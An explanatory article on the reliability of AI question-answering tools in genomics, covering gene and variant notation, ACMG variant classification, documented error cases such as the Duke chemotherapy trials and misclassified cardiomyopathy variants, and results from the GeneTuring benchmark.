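# Reliability of AI question-answering tools in genomics and clinical research

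## Genomic facts and the AI tools asked about them

AI question-answering tools in genomics give ordinary-language answers to questions about genes, stretches of DNA and genetic differences between people. Researchers, clinical laboratories, doctors and patients use them. Some of the answers are false, and these can be hard to notice because a wrong chromosome position has about as many digits as the right one, and a wrong gene name may well belong to a real gene. The difficulty comes partly from the AI models and partly from genomics itself, where a statement is often true under one convention and false under another.

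### Genes and their names

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. *Terminology & Information Model*, a set of definitions from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), uses "sequence" to mean both the physical chain and the string of letters that represents it. Databases and AI models handle only the string. The human genome is about three billion letters long, divided among the chromosomes, and a gene is a stretch of it that cells copy into RNA. Cells use many of these RNA copies to build proteins, reading three letters for each amino acid. Noncoding genes function through their RNA alone.

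The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives each human gene one official symbol, and any other name for the gene is an alias. *Towards an official gene nomenclature for Populus trichocarpa* explains that no other body has this authority. When the committee changes a symbol, it keeps the old one on file. *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* describes a research literature that mixes official symbols with obsolete ones, and old symbols keep becoming synonyms as new ones replace them.

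AI tools can confuse genes that have similar names. In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) taught a language model to query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). One of the examples they wrote for it is a question about the official symbol of LMP10. The search returns the mouse gene Psmb10; the human gene PSMB10, which has LMP10 among its aliases; and an entry named MECL1, which NCBI has since replaced with the PSMB10 record. The right answer is PSMB10, which differs from the mouse gene's symbol only in capitalization. Identifier numbers are safer than names, though each database has its own. The noncoding gene LINC01270 is 284751 at NCBI, 27658 at HGNC and ENSG00000203999 in the European database Ensembl, according to the Atlas of Genetics and Cytogenetics in Oncology and Haematology.

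### One variant, several correct positions

A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence, the standard human sequence that laboratories use for comparison. Each person has 3–4 million variants, according to *Congenital hearing loss*, and only a minority cause a disease on their own. The reference sequence has numbered versions, called builds, and the two in common use are GRCh37 (also known as hg19) and GRCh38 (hg38). When curators fill a gap or fix an error in the reference, every letter further along that chromosome gets a new number, so a position is meaningful only if the build is specified.

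One way around this is to use the rsID, the "rs" number that identifies a variant site in dbSNP, NCBI's database of short variants. It stays the same from build to build. Jin and colleagues included the full dbSNP record for rs1217074595, as of October 2022, in their model's instructions. At this site on chromosome 20, in the gene LINC01270, the reference genome has a G and a very small number of people have an A. The record contains five descriptions of this change.

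| Description in the record | How to read it |
|---|---|
| NC_000020.11:g.50298395G>A | Chromosome 20 in GRCh38, counting from one |
| NC_000020.10:g.48914932G>A | Chromosome 20 in GRCh37, counting from one |
| NC_000020.11:50298394:G:A | Chromosome 20 in GRCh38, counting from zero (SPDI notation) |
| NR_034124.1:n.351G>A | The 351st letter of a noncoding transcript |
| NM_001025463.1:c.*4G>A | The fourth letter after the stop signal in a protein-coding transcript |

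All five are correct, and each is wrong if someone reads it under another row's convention.

Four of them are HGVS descriptions, written in the standard notation begun by the Human Genome Variation Society. An HGVS description gives, in order, a reference sequence with its version number, the type of sequence ("g." for genomic, "c." for coding, "n." for noncoding, "p." for protein), the position and the change. Hart, Fokkema and colleagues (2024), in *HGVS Nomenclature 2024*, call this notation the predominant standard in databases, publications and clinical reports. The version number is easy to overlook, but in the first two rows of the table, only the version number (".11" or ".10") identifies the build.

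Anyone who looks up the GRCh37 position in GRCh38 lands 1,383,463 letters away from the variant. The surrounding sequence has shifted by the same amount. MGeND's *ENST00000653865.2 LINC01270*, a page in a Japanese variant database, lists the start of one LINC01270 transcript at 50,308,869 in GRCh38, and the MGeND page for GRCh37 lists it at 48,925,406. The shift can differ elsewhere on the chromosome because a correction moves only the letters that come after it, so converting between builds requires a mapping file rather than a fixed offset.

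A transcript is one of the RNA versions that cells can make from a gene, and researchers often count a variant's position along a transcript instead of along the chromosome. The transcript on the MGeND page begins more than 10,000 letters beyond rs1217074595, so the variant has no position in that transcript, but it is at position 351 in NR_034124.1. Its position in LINC01270 therefore depends on which transcript is used. For coding variants, the usual remedy is to agree on a transcript and name it. The HGVS standard now recommends the MANE Select transcript where there is one. This is the transcript that NCBI and Ensembl have jointly chosen to represent a protein-coding gene. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, ask clinical laboratories to state both the genome build and the transcript in their reports.

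The number in the remaining row, 50298394, is not an error, although it looks off by one. NCBI's *SPDI* defines a notation with four fields: sequence, position, deleted letters and inserted letters. Positions count the boundaries between letters, starting with 0 just before the first letter. In NCBI's example, changing the fifth letter of the made-up sequence GCTGATG from A to G is written Seq1:4:A:G. A reader who counts from one would go to the fourth letter, find a G instead of the A in the notation, and know that something is wrong. This check fails when the neighbouring letter is the same as the deleted one, and NCBI also permits a shorter form that omits the deleted letter.

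People mix up these conventions. Docs.rs' *annonars 0.2.3*, the documentation of a software library for genetic variants, describes SPDI positions as counting from one, contrary to NCBI's definition. A programmer who applied that description to a position from NCBI would get the adjacent letter in the sequence, with no error message. Language models also learn from public text of this kind.

Repeated bases also make a variant's position ambiguous. If a person lacks one A from a run of several, nobody can tell which A is missing. HGVS places the deletion at the last possible position in the run, while VCF, the file format in which sequencing software usually stores variants, places it at the first. Both describe the same DNA, but a text search for one form will miss the other. *A graph-based approach to variant description extraction from sequences* calls this an obvious drawback of retrieving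 variants by their HGVS descriptions.

### From benign to pathogenic

A variant's position does not show whether it matters, so laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. Richards and colleagues set out this scheme, with coded criteria for combining the evidence, for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), which issued it jointly with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). It applies to Mendelian diseases, which variants in a single gene can cause. Each classification is specific to a disease as well as a variant. Their example is c.1521_1523delCTT, "pathogenic, cystic fibrosis, autosomal recessive", where "recessive" means that a person normally falls ill only with a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The word "pathogenic" alone would leave out the disease and its inheritance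 pattern, which a couple planning a child needs to know.

"Likely" in these class names means more than 90% certain, a threshold that Richards and colleagues themselves call arbitrary. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* reports that the committee thought 90% was enough for a physician to act on and high enough to make later downgrades rare. *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* gives a probability above 99% for "pathogenic" alone.

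A variant of uncertain significance, or VUS, has an estimated 10% to 90% probability of causing disease. Roughly a third of multigene test reports include at least one VUS, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026). They also note that ClinVar, the public US database of variants and their clinical meaning, holds more than 4 million different variants, and that only one laboratory has submitted a report for 78% of them. Most of these variants have therefore probably been found in only one person. When laboratories reclassify a VUS, 75% to 95% of the changes are towards benign. Mighton and colleagues warn against reading "uncertain" as "probably harmful", which will usually be wrong, or as "harmless", which will sometimes mean missing the cause of an illness.

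Published advice differs on whether to test relatives when a patient has a VUS. The immunology review lists no clinical consequences for a VUS and no testing of family members, while Mighton and colleagues include tests of parents and other relatives among the useful next steps. The two sources are probably referring to different kinds of testing. Testing a healthy sister to predict her risk makes little sense when the variant's effect is unknown, but testing an affected uncle may help to determine that effect.

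The scheme is under revision. Version 4.0 will keep the five classes, as ACMG (2025) announced, and add standard low, mid and high subdivisions of the VUS. ClinGen, a US consortium that curates the clinical meaning of genes and variants, offers a calculator, marked as not for clinical use, for trying out the draft.

### How an AI tool arrives at an answer

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions by producing likely next words. Jin and colleagues point out that it has no built-in way to consult a source of truth. If thousands of papers mention a gene's chromosome, the likely next word is also the correct one. If an rsID appears almost nowhere outside a database, the model still gives a chromosome and position fluently, but there is little reason to expect them to be right.

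A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model gives as fact, such as an invented variant, location or citation. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) counted a hallucination whenever a model had understood the question, gave a definite answer and scored zero for it. A model abstains when it says that it cannot answer instead of guessing. Shang and colleagues value abstention because it sends the user to look elsewhere, and their overall score takes a point off for a completely wrong answer but nothing for abstaining.

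Abstentions can also mislead. In one test, Google's Gemini Advanced replied that nobody could determine the organism from the short DNA sequence in the question. This was a fair description of what the model could do from memory, but it understated what was possible with other tools. A system with access to a sequence-matching program answered 85% of the questions in that group correctly.

There are two common ways to give a model a better source of information than its memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, software uses the user's question to search a collection and adds the records or documents it finds to the model's input before the model answers. In a tool call, the model itself writes a request to an outside program or database, such as a web address containing the rsID. The surrounding software sends the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

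A model can still misread the database record it receives when it writes its answer. The dbSNP record for rs1217074595, for example, lists the GRCh38 and GRCh37 positions in adjacent fields, with the SPDI position a few lines above. A model that copies the wrong field gives a wrong answer, even though the number appears in the database.

### Three kinds of question

People ask these tools to look up facts, work on sequences and judge evidence, and what counts as a correct answer depends on the kind of question.

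Lookup questions have answers that are already stored in a database, such as the gene an rsID lies in, a gene's official symbol, or a position in GRCh38. Jin and colleagues call such tasks data-intensive because they require a system to reproduce entries exactly, and contrast them with questions that depend on general knowledge or reasoning. Whether an answer is correct depends on which record it is checked against and on what date.

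An operation on a sequence has to be computed. Aligning a sequence means finding where in a genome it fits best. Translating it means working out the protein it encodes, and designing a primer means choosing a short piece of DNA that will bind next to the region a laboratory wants to copy. A single wrong letter can ruin the result. In another of NCBI's made-up examples, a transcript that begins ATG CCC GGC TAA translates to the amino acids M, P, G and then stops. If an A is inserted after the fifth letter, the cell reads every later group of three differently, and the protein becomes M, P, R, L, K. A model that drops or repeats a letter while copying a long sequence accidentally makes the same kind of change. Ordinary software can redo the calculation and get the same result every time.

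Whether a variant causes disease is a matter of judgement. Laboratories weigh how common the variant is, what it does to the protein and which family members are ill, and competent laboratories can classify the same variant differently. A lookup may return an earlier laboratory's classification, or nothing. The clinical significance field for rs1217074595 was empty in the 2022 record, which means that the record held no classification, not that the variant is benign. A model that reported the blank as "not associated with disease" would be presenting a judgement as a fact.

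GeneTuring, the benchmark that Shang and colleagues built, has 1,600 questions covering gene names, locations, gene functions and sequence alignment. None requires a model to weigh the evidence on whether a patient's variant is pathogenic, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do this.

Users of these tools differ in what they can do with an answer. Researchers mostly want lookups and sequence operations, and Shang and colleagues expect the tools to save the most time for people from other fields who know little genomics. Such a researcher may order primers or start an experiment based on the answer, and lose money and weeks of work if the gene is wrong. A clinical laboratory may use an answer while drafting a report that ends up in a patient's record, which is one reason Richards and colleagues want a board-certified specialist to interpret the results. A doctor who reads that report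 can order further tests, change a treatment or offer testing to relatives.

Patients may have the same report but no specialist to consult. Mighton and colleagues surveyed 828 people, and the 36 patients and patient representatives among them generally favoured reporting uncertain variants in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. That group is small and unusually engaged, but its answers suggest that patients want detail even when it is uncertain. A patient who asks a chatbot about a variant of uncertain significance is asking it to weigh evidence, though the question is often worded as a simple lookup ("what does this variant do?"). The patient can then take the reply to a genetic counsellor or act on it alone.

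## How a wrong gene, sequence or variant leads to harm

A false statement about a gene causes harm only when somebody acts on it. Sometimes a researcher orders the wrong piece of DNA and loses a few weeks of laboratory work. In other cases, a doctor relies on the false statement to choose a cancer drug. The best-documented cases did not involve AI, and many of the mistakes behind them were very simple, such as a list shifted by one row.

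### Wrong sequences in gene research

Much laboratory work on single genes depends on short pieces of DNA or RNA that researchers order by typing out their letters. Some are primers for measuring a gene's activity. Others reduce that activity (a technique called knockdown) so that researchers can see how the cells change. Nobody can tell by eye which gene a twenty-letter sequence matches, so readers rely on the description printed beside it.

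Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, used a program called Seek & Blastn to check whether the sequences in papers matched their descriptions. It extracts each sequence and the text describing it, runs the sequence through a matching program, and flags the paper if the match contradicts the text. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand and confirmed 1,535 wrong sequences in 712 papers.

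| Group of papers | Screened | Flagged | Confirmed with a wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockdown of one of 17 chosen genes | 174 | 144 | 75 |
| The RNA gene miR-145 | 163 | 50 | 31 |
| The cancer drugs cisplatin and gemcitabine | 258 | 100 | 51 |
| All original papers in *Gene*, 2007–2018 | 7,399 | 742 | 128 |
| Open-access papers in *Oncology Reports*, 2014–2018 | 3,778 | 1,709 | 436 |

(The last column counts nine papers twice.) The first three groups are a poor guide to the literature as a whole, because the team chose them for resembling papers already known to be faulty. The rates in the two journals, 1.7% of papers in *Gene* and 11.5% in *Oncology Reports*, are a better guide, though both journals had also published such papers before. These rates are probably too low, since nobody hand-checked the papers that the program passed. The problem also occurs in more prominent journals.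 *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* reports that 251 of 6,647 sequences (3.8%) in *Molecular Cancer* were wrong.

About two thirds of the wrong sequences that Park and colleagues found match a different target from the one the paper names. Among the primers, 276 match the equivalent gene in another species, usually rat or mouse. The papers present another 89 sequences as controls that match no human gene, but they do match one. A knockdown experiment compares cells that have lost a gene's activity with cells that received a harmless control, so if the control also silences a gene, the comparison no longer isolates the gene under study. One such control, which probably silences the gene TPD52L2, appears with slight variations in 31 of the 75 faulty knockdown papers.

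Some of these may be errors of description only, where the laboratory used the right reagent but printed the wrong sequence. The result could then still be true, but anyone who orders the printed sequence will get the wrong reagent. Other papers may describe experiments that nobody did. Park and colleagues suspect that some came from paper mills, organisations alleged to mass-produce fraudulent manuscripts, whose writers may not understand the experiments or have time to check them.

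By March 2021, other authors had cited the 712 papers 17,183 times. Journals had retracted 11 of the papers, but eight of the retraction notices didn't mention the wrong sequences. Gene databases that automatically collect facts from papers had included some of the 712, and some clinical trials had cited them. A statistical model of citation patterns suggested that 15% to 35% of the papers in each group resembled work that clinical research goes on to cite. These findings show that the errors persist and spread. It is a fairly safe inference that they also cause experiments to fail, but the study didn't trace any wrong sequence to a patient.

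### Gene names that turn into dates

When someone enters the human gene symbol MARCH1 in Microsoft Excel, the software may convert it to a date. In 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reported altered gene names in 704 (19.6%) of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, across 18 journals.

The publicity did little to reduce these errors. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found altered names in 30.9% of those with Excel gene lists (3,436 of 11,117). Part of the increase comes from better detection, because their software also caught symbols that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal format for dates. In June 2022 the error was still present in 28 of 81 gene files collected from journals for *Gene Updater*, a repair tool that could correct 22 of the 28. The other six contained entries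 such as "Mar-01", which could have been either MARC1 or MARCH1, and had no gene description to show which was meant.

None of these studies traces a false conclusion to an altered gene name. The most likely effect is that the gene drops out of the next person's analysis, which is a modest loss. The error is also easy to recognise because a date doesn't belong in a column of genes.

### The Duke cancer trials

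In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They started with a standard panel of cancer cell lines whose drug responses were known. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and built a model that classified a patient's tumour by the activity of those genes. Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, and two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce it.

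Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, used the published data and figures to reconstruct what the Duke team must have done. The gene list for the drug cisplatin was one row off. Where the analysis had used row 98 of the data table, for example, the list named the gene in row 97. Moving every entry down one row reproduced 41 of the 45 entries. The other four, for the DNA repair genes ERCC1 (twice), ERCC4 and FANCM, had come from somewhere else, and two of them were not even on the type of chip that had produced the data. Yet the original paper had singled out ERCC1 and ERCC4 as evidence that the list made biological sense, since cells can resist cisplatin by repairing the damage it does to their DNA.

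The other common error was reversing the labels, so that sensitive cells counted as resistant and vice versa. For doxorubicin, the Duke paper reported 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, but the data sets it cited as its source contained 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The "sensitive" group included the cell line NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant" (adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin). The test data had 122 columns but only 84 different samples, one of which appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. After a published correction, the replacement file still labelled six samples as both sensitive and resistant. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source.

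By then, trials were using the tests to choose patients' treatments. The Institute of Medicine's *Gene Expression–Based Tests Developed at Duke University and Used in Clinical Trials* (2012) lists three trials: one in breast cancer, which enrolled 56 of a planned 270 patients, and two in lung cancer, which enrolled 47 of 80 and 24 of 117. One of the lung cancer trials used the pemetrexed test, whose published labels were reversed. If the test worked and the trial used those labels, patients would have been steered towards the drug less likely to help them.

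When Baggerly and Coombes followed the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance, which would make the treatment assignments close to arbitrary. Duke's ethics board had reasoned that the risk was low because the tests only chose among standard treatments. That limits the possible injury, but patients had still joined on the understanding that a working test would guide their care. The statisticians' analysis cannot show how many of the 127 patients did worse than they would have otherwise. One participant told The Cancer Letter, for its article *The Price of Deception*, that her oncologist, who led the breast cancer trial, never mentioned in more than two years that Duke had twice suspended the trials. The oncologist and Duke did not answer the publication's questions.

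The errors persisted despite repeated checks. Baggerly and Coombes had raised problems with the Duke team from November 2006 and published a letter about them a year later. University leaders thought the dispute was about arcane methods, and a protocol committee apparently relied on the journals' acceptance of the papers. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians for a review. During the review, Baggerly reported to the university that all the samples in a newly posted validation set were mislabelled. Duke's leaders kept his report from the reviewers for fear of biasing them. The reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials resumed in February 2010. Duke suspended them again that July, and they never restarted.

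The Duke case involved misconduct as well as honest mistakes. In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had altered data to make the tests look more accurate, including by reversing the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the Institute of Medicine, which describes what is apparently the same data set, 12 labels had changed in each direction, so comparing only the totals with the source would not have revealed the problem. With the true labels, the data no longer supported the test. Because of the misconduct, Duke is a poor guide to how often careful people make such errors, but it is more useful for showing what happens afterwards, since a doctor who receives a drug recommendation cannot tell whether someone reversed the labels behind it by accident or fraud.

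### Benign variants reported as a cause of heart disease

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, affects about one person in 500 and can cause sudden death, including in young athletes. When a laboratory finds the responsible variant in a patient, doctors can test relatives for it. Relatives who carry it get regular heart checks and advice to avoid some sports, and those who don't can usually stop worrying.

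Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, looked for variants that had been reported to cause hypertrophic cardiomyopathy but were too common to do so. They used DNA data from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans in the general population. Of the 94 supposedly harmful variants found in these people, five accounted for about three quarters of all occurrences. All five were much more common among Black Americans, with carrier rates from 2.9% to 27.1%. The disease affects one person in 500, so a variant carried by a quarter of a population cannot be a strong cause of it.

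The team then searched the records of a leading testing laboratory in Boston and found that the laboratory had reported two of these variants to patients as "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". Seven patients received such a report about one of the two variants between 2005 and 2007. Five were of African ancestry, and the records gave no ancestry for the other two. Six other patients' reports listed one of the same two variants as uncertain or debated. The laboratory has since reclassified both variants as benign.

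The studies that first blamed these two variants used 85 and 100 healthy people as controls, and neither explicitly included Black people among them. One study did include patients of African ancestry, so a variant common in that population could appear among the patients and be absent from the controls. Manrai and colleagues calculated the chance that a more diverse control group would have exposed the mistake. The rarer variant, MYBPC3 G278E, is on 1.57% of gene copies among Black Americans and 0.0122% among white Americans. In a group of 200 controls, 10% of them Black, the 20 Black participants have 40 copies of the gene. The chance that none of the 40 carries the variant is 0.9843 to the power of 40, or about 53%. Allowing for the other 180 people, the study would have about an even chance of finding the variant in a healthy person. With 200 white controls, the chance would be about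 5%.

In these figures, one appearance in a healthy control is enough to classify a variant as benign. That standard is lenient, because some people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy have no symptoms and could be mistaken for healthy controls. But the frequencies of these five variants in the larger data set leave little doubt that they are benign.

Most of the 13 patients had the disease or signs of it, so the false result mattered mainly to their families. A relative with the harmless variant might have years of unnecessary scans and give up a sport. A relative without it might be told they needed no further checks despite having inherited the true, unidentified cause, which is the more dangerous mistake. For a patient whose diagnosis was in doubt, a false "pathogenic" result could also make doctors more likely to implant a defibrillator. Manrai and colleagues describe these as possible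 consequences. The records did not show whether anyone had contacted the families again, and the study documents the false reports but no actual unnecessary implant or death. The harm to relatives is a strong inference from how doctors use such reports.

The correction also spread slowly. In 2016 the Human Gene Mutation Database, an expert-curated catalogue, still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing, so a doctor or program that looked them up there would have got the outdated classification.

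### Uncertain variants that people read as answers

The Boston reports were wrong about how certain the evidence was. Readers can make the same mistake with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), even when the laboratory has labelled it correctly. If doctors treat a VUS as the cause of disease, a patient with one in a breast cancer gene could have unnecessary surgery, and doctors might stop looking for the real cause of another patient's illness.

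In the 2026 ACMG statement, Mighton and colleagues say that mistaking a VUS for a cause, or dismissing one as irrelevant, can lead to inappropriate medical care. They don't estimate how many patients this affects. Most reclassified VUSs move towards benign. If those variants are typical of all VUSs, most surgery based on a VUS is done for a harmless variant.

The statement's main advice is about which VUSs a patient should hear of at all. Laboratories should report a VUS when the person has symptoms and the gene fits them. They should generally not report one when the person is healthy and has no relevant family history, as in population screening, the sequencing of newborns, or a search for unrelated risks in someone's genome. This may seem odd, because the variant is the same in both people. The difference is in how likely a harmful variant was before the test. Suppose that the evidence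 on a variant makes it nine times as likely to be harmful, in terms of odds. If the chance was 10% beforehand, it rises to 50%. If it was 1%, it rises to only about 8%. (The numbers are made up, but the reasoning is the statement's.)

Exceptions apply when more is at stake or more is known. When a couple is planning children, for example, a laboratory may report one partner's VUS near the pathogenic end of the range if the other partner has a harmful variant in the same gene. For routine reports, Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend printing the new subdivisions (low, mid and high) with an explanation. They suggest that laboratories move the low group to a separate section or consider leaving it out, especially in cancer testing, where the chance of finding a cause is small. Laboratories should also say which follow-up test could resolve the uncertainty. In their survey, only 46.2% supported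 leaving out VUSs unrelated to symptoms or family history when a laboratory scans a person's chromosomes after birth for missing or extra segments.

People whose ancestry is rare in genetic databases get more VUSs and fewer clear diagnoses. Much as in the heart disease study, this is because laboratories have less evidence on the variants these people carry.

A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) can also cause harm later, if a laboratory reclassifies it and the patient never finds out. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) reviewed the health records and test reports of 5,158 adults at two academic medical centres and describes systematic gaps in how patients learn of VUSs and their reclassification. ACMG guidance makes the laboratory, the clinician and the patient share responsibility for communicating a reclassification. Andrew Stergachis, the study's corresponding author, told the Brotman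 Baty Institute's *Imprecision medicine* that sharing responsibility in this way leaves no one responsible.

### What AI changes

None of these studies traces an injury to an AI-generated answer about a gene or variant, so the expectation that AI will add to the harm is an inference from these older errors and from how language models work. The absence of such cases is not evidence that they are rare, because several of the studies predate chatbots.

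The most obvious difference is that a language model's mistakes tend to be worded like right answers, while a damaged spreadsheet at least has a date where a gene should be. Expertise gives some protection against implausible errors but much less against plausible ones, as the cisplatin list suggests. ERCC1 and ERCC4 were exactly the genes a well-informed reader would hope to see on it, and the authors took them as support for the result.

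Patients now ask these questions too. Baggerly and Coombes were professional statisticians with access to the raw data, and they still had to compare files across several papers to find out what had gone wrong, whereas a patient using a chatbot has only its answer. The patient may also leave out information that determines what a VUS means, such as whether they have symptoms or sick relatives. Someone who has obtained their own raw sequence data can ask about variants that a laboratory would have deliberately left out of its report. The ACMG advice works by withholding weak findings from healthy people, and a tool that comments on any variant could undo that.

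The volume of papers matters mainly because checking them is slow. Seek & Blastn screened over 11,700 papers, but people then had to verify the sequences in 3,423 of them by hand. If language models make it easier to write papers about experiments that the author doesn't understand, faulty sequences could appear faster than anyone can check them. AI tools could also help prevent these errors. Software can search for a sequence's true match, and an AI tool that ran this search before answering could have caught the TPD52L2 control, which people failed to catch before it got into 31 papers.

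It is reasonable to worry that one model will repeat the same error to many people, as earlier tools have done. Excel has altered the same gene symbols for thousands of authors, and the Human Gene Mutation Database gave the same four classifications to everyone who consulted it. A chatbot's errors may be harder to find afterwards than these were. The 712 papers are public, so anyone can reread them, and the Boston laboratory could use its old reports to identify patients who had received a false one. A chatbot's answers are in private conversations, and a clinic that learns of a recurring mistake has no list of the people who acted on it. However, a company that corrects its model corrects it for every later user, while most of the faulty papers are still in print.

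An AI tool should be compared with the people and software that would otherwise do the same job. The published error rates don't settle that comparison, because they count papers in one study, single sequences in another and spreadsheet files in a third. They do show that the existing standard is far from perfect and that adding a human reviewer is not enough in itself. The Duke tests went through journals, a protocol committee, an ethics board and an outside review, and patients were still enrolling. Two people found the errors by going back to the data.

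## Answers from a model's memory

A language model without a database or search engine answers from what it retained from its training text. This works well enough for much of genetics. For example, a model is very unlikely to get the gene behind cystic fibrosis wrong. But models get some facts that look just as simple wrong almost every time.

### Why some facts are hard to recall

Identifiers cause many of the failures. The gene symbol PSMB10 is short for a description (proteasome subunit beta 10), so a model that has not retained the full name can still work out most of it. The Ensembl number for LINC01270, ENSG00000203999, is arbitrary, and the neighbouring numbers don't help identify the gene. A model that has not retained the pairing can only guess, and with roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes to choose from, it will almost always guess wrong. The rsIDs of variants are just as arbitrary,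 and most of them rarely appear in text outside databases.

To identify from memory where a random stretch of human DNA comes from, a model would need to have memorized nearly the whole three-billion-letter genome. To write out a stretch, it must get every letter right. A model that got each letter right 99% of the time would produce a 150-letter sequence without a mistake only about 22% of the time.

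Models also process DNA in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter. In ordinary English, a token is often a whole word. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes two-option questions built around 1,000-letter sequences, which came to about 402 tokens each in Meta's Llama 4, so a typical token covered two or three letters. This probably makes single letters harder for models to track, although the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect.

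### The GeneTuring benchmark

GeneTuring, the benchmark by Shang and colleagues, has 16 modules of 100 questions each. In the table, a SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism) is a variant in a single DNA letter.

| Module | What the model has to give | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gene name extraction | The gene and protein names in a sentence | By overlap with the right list |
| Gene alias | The official symbol for an alias | By overlap with the right answer |
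| Gene name conversion | The symbol for an Ensembl number | None |
| Gene location | The chromosome a gene is on | None |
| SNP location | The chromosome a variant is on | None |
| Gene–SNP association | The gene linked to a variant | None |
| Protein-coding genes | Whether a gene codes for a protein | None |
| Gene–disease association | The genes linked to a disease | By share of the right genes named |
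| Gene ontology | The biological process that a list of genes has in common | Half for a partial match |
| TF regulation | Whether a regulatory protein activates or represses a gene | None |
| Human DNA alignment | The chromosome a sequence of 100–150 letters comes from | None |
| Multi-species DNA alignment | The species a sequence comes from | Half for a broader group that includes it |
| Human alignment programming | Code that finds the chromosome | Half for relevant code that runs but misses the answer |
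| Multi-species alignment programming | Code that finds the species | Half for relevant code that runs but misses the answer |
| Amino acid translation | The protein that a gene's DNA encodes | None |
| DNA sequence extraction | The letters at a given position | None |

Shang and colleagues tested ten set-ups. Seven were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o with and without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Advanced, and two older models trained on biomedical papers, BioGPT and BioMedLM. The other three were two versions of GeneGPT and the team's own SeqSnap, all of which could query NCBI's databases. Each set-up answered every question three times, and the team graded all 48,000 answers by hand.

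They report four measures. Comprehension is the share of questions the model understood. Hallucination is the share of understood questions that scored zero, and "incapacity awareness" is the share of understood questions where the model said it could not answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions with a right or partly right answer.

These figures are hard to compare between modules. Random guessing would get about half the protein-coding questions right but almost no Ensembl numbers. The gene–disease module gives credit for each correct gene and does not penalize wrong ones, so a reply that names the right gene and five irrelevant ones gets full marks.

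The overall score penalizes errors more strictly, giving minus one for a completely wrong answer and zero for an abstention. Two models that each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy, but one that gets the other 60 completely wrong averages −0.2, while one that abstains on them averages 0.4. A reply that shows the model misunderstood the question also counts as zero, so the score does not distinguish confusion from abstention.

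### What web access changed

GPT-4o got 99% of the Ensembl conversions wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Web access almost certainly explains a change this large, though the two versions may have differed in other ways, since one ran through OpenAI's programming interface and the other through the ChatGPT website. Web access also greatly reduced errors on aliases and gene locations.

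Web access made little difference on the two variant modules. Without it, GPT-4o got almost every SNP location wrong, about the same as random guessing among 24 chromosomes. Shang and colleagues think the likely explanation is that gene names and numbers appear together on many web pages, while many variants are rare and have little or no documentation online, but they did not test this.

The right answers came from NCBI's public online files, and SeqSnap answered every question in both modules by querying NCBI directly. An ordinary web search probably doesn't bring up those database records, so a user who sees that a chatbot has searched the web can't assume that it has looked up the variant.

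On sequence alignment and extraction, the models without a database connection scored close to zero or abstained. Models did better at translating sequences into amino acids, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with web access were the most accurate. This fits the difference between recalling an answer and working it out. Translation requires only the genetic code, a table of 64 three-letter combinations printed in most biology textbooks, although the model must apply it hundreds of times without error.

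The models abstained often on the two alignment modules and rarely on Ensembl conversion, even though they failed at both. Sequence alignment is recognisably a job for software, so a model can learn from its training text to decline it. The wording of an Ensembl question doesn't show whether the model has retained that particular number. If this is the reason, models are least likely to abstain on short factual questions that look easy, which is where users most need them to.

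These scores are out of date. The tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from January to June 2024, and BioGPT and BioMedLM are older still.

### Newer models without tools

A limited search found no published test of late-2026 models on comparable questions without tools. The closest is *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 1,600 GeneTuring questions. Without tools, the best model got 15.8% right.

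That figure is not comparable with the 2024 results, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference answer. A model that replied with a full sentence could be marked wrong even if the sentence was true, and this part of the test gave the models no instructions about format. The result suggests that newer models had not simply memorised the benchmark's answers, but it doesn't show how often the models were wrong.

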